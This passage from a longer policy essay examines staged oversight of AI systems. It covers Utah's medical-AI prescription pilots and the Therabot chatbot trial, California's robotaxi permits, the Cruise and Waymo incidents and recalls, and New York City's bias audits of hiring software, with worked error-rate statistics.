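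The advice did not quickly produce rules. Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025) noted in December 2025 that the FDA had not yet approved any generative AI tool for mental health. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* described the agency as just beginning to develop its framework. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products to leave more wearable devices outside its oversight. When Utah let AI handle prescriptions, the agency signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

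### What a trial of a therapy chatbot can show

The best-known clinical evidence for a generative therapy chatbot was published several months before the committee met, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025). The trial tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built by training a language model on therapy conversations that experts wrote for the purpose.

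They recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to receive access to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The first group received daily prompts to use the chatbot for four weeks and could keep using it for another four. Everyone filled in questionnaires about their symptoms.

| Symptoms | Average fall after 4 weeks: Therabot | Waiting list | Average fall after 8 weeks: Therabot | Waiting list |
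|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.1 points | 2.6 | 7.9 points | 4.2 |
| Anxiety | 2.3 points | 0.1 | 3.2 points | 1.1 |
| Eating disorder concerns | 9.8 points | 1.7 | 10.2 points | 3.7 |

The rows are based on different questionnaires, so the sizes of the changes can't be compared between them. The depression scale runs from 0 to 27, and clinicians often treat a change of five points as meaningful for one patient. The average Therabot user improved by more than five points, and the average person on the waiting list improved by less. Participants used the chatbot for more than six hours on average and rated their relationship with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

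These results are encouraging. Many people with depression improve in a couple of months anyway, as the right-hand column shows, so without the waiting-list group the researchers would have credited Therabot with all 7.9 points of improvement instead of 3.7.

But a waiting list is easy to outperform, because people on it know they are getting nothing, while people with a new app expect to feel better and get daily attention. The makers of Rejoyn, a depression app that the FDA cleared in 2024, compared it with a sham app instead. (Rejoyn gives fixed exercises and lessons and does not generate text.) The Therabot trial does not show whether the chatbot is better than a sham app, a self-help book or a human therapist.

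The trial also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, whom a bad reply could harm most. Staff read the conversations after the messages had been sent. They stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an unsuitable response, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot monitored by staff, which is a different product from the same chatbot released without monitoring. Eight weeks was also too short to find out whether people become dependent on it.

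### Utah's legal waiver

Utah gathers evidence differently, by letting companies treat paying customers under supervision that loosens in stages. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's commerce department, and gave it the power to arrange temporary waivers of state rules. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells a company to explain what its product does, which rule is in the way and who would use it. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, the office's director, Zach Boyd, acknowledges that doctors regard the division of work in medicine as "kind of sacred", but says his department changes such divisions all the time.

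Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video appointments with doctors, was the first company to get a waiver for prescriptions. The parties signed the contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), in October 2025, although the word "draft" remains in its heading. It runs for twelve months and can be extended once, by up to twelve more.

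Under the agreement, the state will not pursue Doctronic for practising without a licence when its AI renews a prescription. It also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, as long as the doctor has had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, which is a stronger power than most company-created boards have. Doctronic must send the office a monthly report that includes complaints and how often doctors agreed with the AI.

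A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the details against a national prescription network, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. When a journalist tried the system for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), it did not renew a normally eligible prescription and passed the request to a doctor.

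Doctronic's application relied partly on a study of 500 urgent-care appointments. The company's chief executive was one of the study's co-authors. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in all but four cases (99.2 percent), but its leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81 percent. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

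Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports 192 permitted drugs. They range from those with very little risk, such as vitamin D, to those that need care, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the office signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others, which will test tools and report back.

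One pilot lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's appointment. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Issuing a new prescription is harder than renewing one in that no doctor has already decided that the patient should have the drug, but a mistake would probably do less harm than one with a heart drug.

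Both pilots loosen supervision in three stages:

| Supervision | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each decision before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A doctor checks a sample | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | A sample each week |

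Axios, citing Politico, reported that doctors would review Doctronic's first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The signed agreement requires review only for the first 250 patients overall. If those patients were spread evenly over 192 drugs, there would be fewer than two per drug.

Nolla's contract is somewhat stricter than Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm and allows it to share data with outside auditors vetted by the office. Doctronic's agreement does not provide for outside auditors or require the doctors who review the AI's decisions to be independent of the company. In both cases, the state emphasizes that it is not endorsing the product.

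### What 100 or 500 good results prove

If doctors check Nolla's first 100 prescriptions and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero.

Let *p* be the chance of a serious error in any one case. The chance of avoiding an error in one case is 1 − *p*, so the chance of avoiding one in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* that would make a perfect run only 5 percent likely:

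(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

After 100 cases without an error, the results are still compatible with an error rate as high as one in 33 patients, and after 500, with a rate as high as one in 167. The true rate may be much lower. But at one in 167, or 0.6 percent, the AI would make about 60 serious errors in treating 10,000 people. That may be tolerable for acne creams but probably not for blood thinners, so Doctronic's longer first two stages are appropriate.

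The same calculation applies to Therabot. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a hundred, there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no such case among 106 users.

The stages are likely to catch common failures but much less likely to catch rare ones. An error that affects one patient in twenty is almost certain to occur in the first 100 cases, when a doctor can stop it before the patient gets the drug. An error that affects one patient in a thousand has only about a 40 percent chance of occurring in the first 500 cases.

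Averages can also hide errors in small groups. Some acne drugs are unsafe in pregnancy, including one or two applied to the skin. If 2 percent of Nolla's patients were pregnant, the first 500 would include about ten of them. Even if all ten results were perfect, the upper limit on the error rate for that group would be 26 percent (calculated with the exact formula, because the shortcut is inaccurate for such small numbers). Reviewers could test such cases separately with invented patients, quickly and without putting anyone at risk.

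The calculation also assumes that the doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limits double, to 6 percent after 100 cases and 1.2 percent after 500. Doctors who review the same patient answers as the AI cannot easily tell when a patient has forgotten to mention a drug. Some harms appear only months later, perhaps after the patient has stopped using the service.

Sampling is weaker still. If Doctronic's doctors check 5 percent of renewals, an error that occurs once in a thousand renewals will appear in their sample about once every 20,000 renewals. By then about twenty patients will have received a wrong renewal. Complaints from patients and pharmacists may reveal the problem earlier, and the agreement lets both ask for a doctor. The office would do better to have doctors check more renewals for riskier drugs and fewer for vitamins.

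Doctronic's plan has a bigger weakness in how it handles updates. It includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, but it has no rule for restarting the patient count after the AI changes. An FDA-style change control plan would fill this gap by specifying which changes send the system back to the first stage.

Neither pilot's stages require a comparison group. Human doctors make mistakes with renewals too, and patients who cannot get an appointment may run out of medicine, so an AI with a small error rate might still leave people better off. A randomized comparison with ordinary renewals could test this, whereas the staged reviews mainly show whether doctors agree with the AI. Failures are easier to notice under California's staged permits for driverless cars, because a crash is usually obvious.

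Doctronic's agreement lists agreement rates among its measures but sets no passing score for any measure. The state has promised to require consistent safety before each new stage, so officials must decide what counts as consistent. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, asks whether software that detects sepsis is good enough at 95 percent accuracy, or 80, or 70, and answers that nobody knows. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), Anderson considers proving that such tools work a bigger obstacle than policy. Utah's pilots can supply some of that proof, but they would supply more if the state set the passing scores in advance.

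### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter that strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* notes that the pilot had been running since January. Tanner reports that the board feared for patients' safety and saw a prescription renewal as a clinical decision that requires reassessing the patient. For example, Anderson writes, a patient's blood tests may have changed enough that a doctor would adjust the drug instead of renewing it. In the letter, the board members also warned against letting AI or financial motives override doctors' duty to patients.

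The state replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the plan included many of their suggestions. Officials denied any financial interest in the outcome. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that the board should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting. They also invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

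The state had a good case for continuing the pilot during the first stage, because doctors were making the final decisions and stopping would have ended the collection of evidence without protecting patients much. The case is weaker for the later stages, which made the pilot controversial. When a doctor reviews a renewal afterwards, the patient may have already taken the drug by the time the doctor corrects it.

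The board also had a reasonable complaint about its own role. Boyd explained the safeguards to it in March, two months after the launch. The board has medical expertise and is independent of Doctronic, but like Zurich's ethics committee, it could not stop what it objected to. Only the office that agreed to the pilot can stop it, and that office may find it awkward to admit a mistake. The office could reduce this problem by letting the board decide when a pilot moves to its next stage.

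In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need access to health records from a patient's regular doctor. It compared the information available to the AI with what doctors usually have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because some doctors renew a drug without reviewing much information. But a doctor's office can usually look up a recent blood test, while the AI depends on patients to report their results.

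In November 2026, Tanner reports, a practitioner was still authorizing every Doctronic request, so the loss of supervision that the board feared had not happened. Either the pilot had treated fewer than 250 patients in ten months, or the state had kept the first stage going longer than the agreement required.

### Utah's draft law

The state has since moved closer to the board's view of what counts as supervision. On 24 November 2026 the office published draft legislation on medical AI, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes. Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and can change or reject it. Review does not count if it covers only a sample, happens afterwards, or is done by a clinician with too many cases or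 too little time.

By this definition, the second and third stages of both pilots have no meaningful review. The draft would still allow them, but only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. No agreement could waive liability for malpractice, and patients could sue the company that controls such a system as they would a health care provider. This would give companies a strong financial reason to find the errors that a sample misses.

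Even a doctor who checks every case may lean towards agreeing with the AI. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the story involved no AI, 56 percent sided with the patient who sued, compared with 73 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed. Doctors who overrule an AI therefore have reason to fear blame if it turns out to be right. In a second study, about 75 percent sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, but 53 percent sided against one who had also read it beforehand.

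Utah could use this order in the first stage of its pilots by having doctors record their own decisions before they see the AI's. This would take doctors a little more time, but how often they agree with the AI would then be much better evidence that the AI is right.

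## Robotaxi permits and crash investigations in California

California also loosens its supervision of driverless cars in stages, but the stages depend on miles driven instead of the number of patients. A company needs permission from two state agencies to run a robotaxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers.

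### The permit ladder

The California DMV's first permit allows testing with a trained driver at the wheel, ready to take over. The testing rules, in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, require a company to have already tested its cars in controlled conditions that resemble the roads they will use, and to prove that it can pay $5 million in damages. A second permit allows testing with nobody in the driver's seat. During testing, the company may give the public rides but cannot charge for them. The third permit, for deployment, lets the company put the cars into regular service.

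California tightened its permit rules in April 2026, and a company must now drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage before it can move to the next, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious crash shows only, with 95% confidence, that such crashes happen less than about once every 17,000 miles, and many Americans drive nearly that far in a year. The requirement will stop a company whose cars are obviously unsafe, but it can't show that a company's cars are as safe as human drivers.

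For that, the DMV relies mainly on a safety case, which is the company's structured, evidence-backed argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk of death or injury. The company has to describe the conditions its cars can handle, how it tests for foreseen and unforeseen dangers, how long messages take to travel between a car and remote staff, and how it investigates incidents. The part about unforeseen dangers is fairly close to the list of unknowns that Miller and colleagues wanted after Tay. But the company writes the safety case itself, and the rules set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. The DMV may consult outside experts but doesn't have to. An application to test with a driver costs $3,600 for up to ten cars, which would cover little expert review.

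The 2026 rules also gave the DMV more information about driverless cars on the road and more ways to restrict them. Police can send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must report hard braking, system failures and cars immobilized in traffic, along with the miles they drive, so the DMV can calculate how often these events happen per mile and may notice problems before anyone is hurt. The DMV can also limit how many cars a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive, without suspending its whole permit.

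Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements did not change. The commission issues its own permits for free and paid rides, with and without a driver, and asks applicants for a passenger safety plan. The two agencies can move at different speeds. The DMV widened Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, but CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that service in San Diego still needed the commission's approval. The commission gave that approval in August 2026, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (2026).

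Thirty-six companies have permits to test with a driver, but only six have ever received a permit to test without one, according to a California Assembly analysis. Companies with test permits drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

### Cruise and the missing part of the video

According to the same analysis, Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. On 10 August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission had voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city objected, partly because its fire department had recorded 55 incidents of robotaxis getting in its way. John Reynolds, a commissioner and former Cruise lawyer, voted in favour because he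 believed the technology could make roads safer. He acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. This lack of data seems a good reason to have expanded more slowly. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

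Cruise met with several agencies the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video.

| Date | Reviewer | What it learned or did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | DMV | Met Cruise and, by its own account, did not learn of the dragging |
| 13 October 2023 | DMV | Received the full video, after another agency had told it about the dragging |
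| 19 October 2023 | Public Utilities Commission | Received the full video |
| 24 October 2023 | DMV | Suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits |
| January 2024 | Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired | Reported on how Cruise had dealt with regulators |
| June 2024 | Public Utilities Commission | Approved a penalty of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Federal road safety regulator | Imposed a penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports |
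| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Agreed a criminal fine of $500,000 |

The DMV gave two grounds for the suspension, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV took eleven days to get evidence for either, and it learned of the dragging only because two agencies exchanged information. Cruise's cars kept driving with the same software during those eleven days.

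Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and found that more than 100 people at Cruise had known about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV. Staff had planned to play the video without commentary, but a bad internet connection interfered, and they did not describe the missing part. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. An investigator paid by the company can evidently uncover many embarrassing facts, but I would put less weight on its view of the client's motives.

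The financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more. It stopped driverless service across the country within days, and its chief executive resigned in November 2023. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition.

More test miles would probably not have revealed the fault. When Cruise recalled its software, it estimated that a similar crash with a serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A reviewer could have found it with much less effort by asking what the car would do with a person underneath it, then testing that with a dummy.

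### Who licenses, who recalls and who investigates

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, does not license robotaxis, but since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It can also investigate defects and order recalls. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. Cruise had also reported its crash promptly but left out the dragging, so a reporting deadline is of limited use unless the regulator also gets the raw recording.

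The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but does not issue permits or order recalls, so it has no earlier decision of its own to defend.

Robotaxi software recalls are unusual because the company typically owns every car. Nobody has to take a car to a garage, and the company may fix the defect before the public hears about it.

### School buses and a fleet that changes overnight

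Most American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software generally accounted for this rule and also had a feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo released software in August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, classified themselves as blocking it, and drove past its extended stop arm.

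The company's change to one part of the system caused a fault in another part that had previously worked. Much of the preparation presumably took place during the summer holidays, when few school buses are on the road. Most of the fleet received the new software in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a single incident. It reasoned that there had probably been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company installed corrected software on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The fleet had driven perhaps 18 million miles since the faulty release became widespread. On 2 December, Waymo's internal safety board decided to declare a recall. The company filed its report eight days later, more than three weeks after updating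 the last car.

This is a good record of what happened, and it is quick by car industry standards, but NHTSA had not tested the correction. Austin's school district counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had stopped.

The violations continued after the update, and almost a year later, in November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. Later versions may have solved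 the problem, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it.

One of the later incidents involved an error by a remote assistant, a cause that the recall report does not mention. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on while the stop arms were still out.

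No correction to the car's predictions would have prevented that mistake. The fault lay with the assistant, or perhaps with the picture, training or time the assistant was given. The NTSB is well suited to investigating such mistakes because it looks at everything that contributed to an incident, whereas a recall concerns a defect in a product. Human drivers in Austin did poorly too, with five other vehicles passing the same bus. California's 2026 rules require training for remote assistants, but they don't apply in Texas.

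### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. By the following June, it had recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents, in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and describes the recall as the fleet's sixth. Waymo had no permanent fix yet, so it kept its cars off freeways, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA also records that, to deal with flooded roads that spring, Waymo updated its maps and tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy.

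Restricting where the cars go is a sensible way to handle a fault that nobody knows how to fix, but it is hard to decide when to lift the restriction. Waymo returned to freeways in late July, after announcing software updates. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

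The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo provides evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo's robotaxis still make more than half a million trips a week on other roads. Waymo also stopped using freeways in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

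Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident, and no car hit anything. The DMV could still act because its rules define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. The DMV's power over permits gives it an important advantage over NHTSA's handling of the school buses, because Waymo has to show that its correction works before the cars return to the freeway. After the school-bus recall, the cars kept driving, and NHTSA had to find out for itself whether the correction had failed.

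### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If these figures are even roughly right, the freeway ban could do harm, because some passengers will now make the same journeys with a human driver.

The best published evidence comes from Waymo itself. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, compares the company's driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. The human crash rates come from police reports, adjusted for minor crashes that people don't report. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer in which a pedestrian was injured. The 85 percent figure is rough because there were very few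 serious crashes. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the paper after peer review, and anyone can check Waymo's crash data against the crash reports that NHTSA publishes.

A second comparison used insurance claims. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers in the same areas. Insurers have their own reasons to get such numbers right, but Waymo helped conduct the study. An independent group with full access to the mileage data should repeat both studies.

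Deaths are too rare for either study to provide much evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do.

Waymo's cars are quite likely much safer than the average driver on city streets, but Kusano and colleagues studied only surface streets, so their results are a poor guide to freeways. The cars can also have an excellent average crash rate and still repeat one particular mistake. The school-bus violations that led to the recall caused no collisions, so crash rates would not include them. The people most at risk from the mistakes in November were construction workers, who, like the truck driver in the Tesla crash, had not chosen to take part. The DMV was right to restrict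 Waymo's access to freeways after the company's summer software updates failed to keep its cars out of construction zones. Its decision would be easier to defend if it said how rare such mistakes must become before the cars can return.

### Britain's inspectors

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to appoint dedicated inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. The inspectors can enter premises, demand information and take away evidence. Under the Act, their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, not to assign blame. Like the NTSB, they report their findings but do not decide who may operate.

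The inspectors are less independent than the NTSB in one respect. The transport secretary both appoints them and authorizes the vehicles, so an inspector may have to criticize a decision by their own minister. But the NTSB also covers aircraft, ships, trains and pipelines, and can investigate only a few road incidents each year. Specialists could examine many more, including near misses.

The Act also addresses the problem Cruise exposed by making it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information it should have given them. Senior managers can be personally liable. The standard for authorizing a vehicle is also clearer than California's, since self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk drivers. None of this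 has been tested much yet, because the government expects to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027.

### What could work for chatbots

A chatbot's developer often has the complete conversation, which is as good a record as Cruise's video. A regulator investigating a serious incident should get that record directly, along with the exact version of the model and anything it had stored about the user. A regulator that relied on a company summary, or on a meeting where staff showed selected parts, would repeat the DMV's mistake.

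Finding the incidents is much harder. A robotaxi's sensors usually register a collision, and people outside the company can see the car. Austin's school buses have cameras that film vehicles passing them, so the district could count violations without asking Waymo. Private conversations have no outside observers, so reviewers would have to rely on families, doctors and schools to report harm. They would also have to run test accounts to look for behaviour that nobody has complained about, and they would still miss a great deal.

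Counting is also difficult. Miles are a reasonable denominator for crashes, but total conversations are a poor one for chatbot failures, because a thousand conversations about recipes don't show how a chatbot treats someone who is suicidal. Companies would need to report how many risky conversations took place as well as how many went wrong. California's reports of hard braking could be a model for counting some failures before anyone is harmed. The equivalent might be a conversation in which a user described a plan for suicide and the chatbot did not suggest getting help. The company's software would have to recognize such conversations, so someone outside the company should check a sample of the conversations it classified as harmless.

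Companion chatbots also have no obvious equivalent of the average human driver. They could plausibly be compared with a friend, a therapist or a search engine, and the results would differ. Comparing a new version with the previous one is easier and would at least show whether an update had made things worse, but not whether the earlier version was acceptable, as OpenAI's return to GG demonstrated.

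An investigator like the NTSB could help most with attribution. A video can show that a car dragged someone, but a suicide usually has several causes, and a court may never be able to determine whether a chatbot was decisive. An investigator that does not have to assign blame can ask whether the chatbot did anything that would be dangerous if it happened again, which is easier to answer. After examining twenty deaths, it might find that many involved long conversations or stored memories, much as the NTSB looked beyond Waymo's software and found that a remote assistant was involved.

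Targeted restrictions should also work for chatbots. A regulator could make a company switch off memory, exclude children or restore an older version until it showed that it had fixed a fault, while everyone else kept using the product. Restricting a chatbot by topic is harder than keeping a robotaxi off freeways, because Waymo knows exactly where a freeway begins, but a conversation about homework can turn into one about self-harm without the user announcing it.

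## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

Bias in hiring software shows up only when someone compares the results for many applicants, because there is no single visible failure, such as a crash, to reveal it. Since 5 July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers that use it to commission this comparison every year and publish the results.

### What the law requires

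New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. Screening at any stage counts, so a program that sorts CVs before anyone reads them may need an audit even if people make every later decision. The law covers only jobs tied to an office in the city, and it exempts searching a database for people to invite to apply.

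The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other evidence.

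An employer that uses such a tool must:

- have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it;
- publish a summary of the results on the careers section of its website, and keep it there for at least six months after last using the tool;
- tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

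Employers can meet the notice requirement by posting a general notice on their careers page. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. An applicant who distrusts the software may have to look for work elsewhere.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, a negligible sum for a large bank. They add that the law is unclear about whether the fine applies per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

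The employer must get the audit, although a vendor usually builds and maintains the software. The auditor must be capable of impartial judgement and must not have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the vendor or an employer that uses the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor. The department does not approve auditors, according to its answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

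### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Suppose a program screens 200 men and 200 women for interviews:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 36 | 18% | 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60 |

The women got through 60 percent as often as the men. The auditor must calculate this ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined, so that the averages for women and for Black applicants do not hide a problem affecting Black women, for example. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

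With 200 people in each group, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.42 to 0.86, and it would be much wider for a group of 20. The required calculations do not include this interval, so readers can easily give too much weight to a ratio based on a few people.

American regulators have used the same arithmetic for decades. Under the federal four-fifths guideline, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. In the example, the program would have to select 48 women instead of 36 to reach 0.8. The guideline is a rule of thumb. An employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a higher ratio does not rule out discrimination.

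Local Law 144 has no pass mark. It allows an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.60 to publish the result and keep using the software. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The department's rule includes a hypothetical audit of a program that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. That ratio is based on only twelve women, but the example would satisfy the law.

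Leaving out a pass mark has some merit. A low ratio can have an innocent explanation, and a strict limit of 0.80 might mainly produce many audits with ratios just above it. Even without a pass mark, the law could have required an employer with a low ratio to explain it, or to test the tool again after changing it.

### What the ratio misses

The audit doesn't check whether the applicants a tool selects are any better at the job than those it rejects, which matters to rejected applicants of any race or sex. A program that picked applicants at random would be useless, but its impact ratios would be close to 1.

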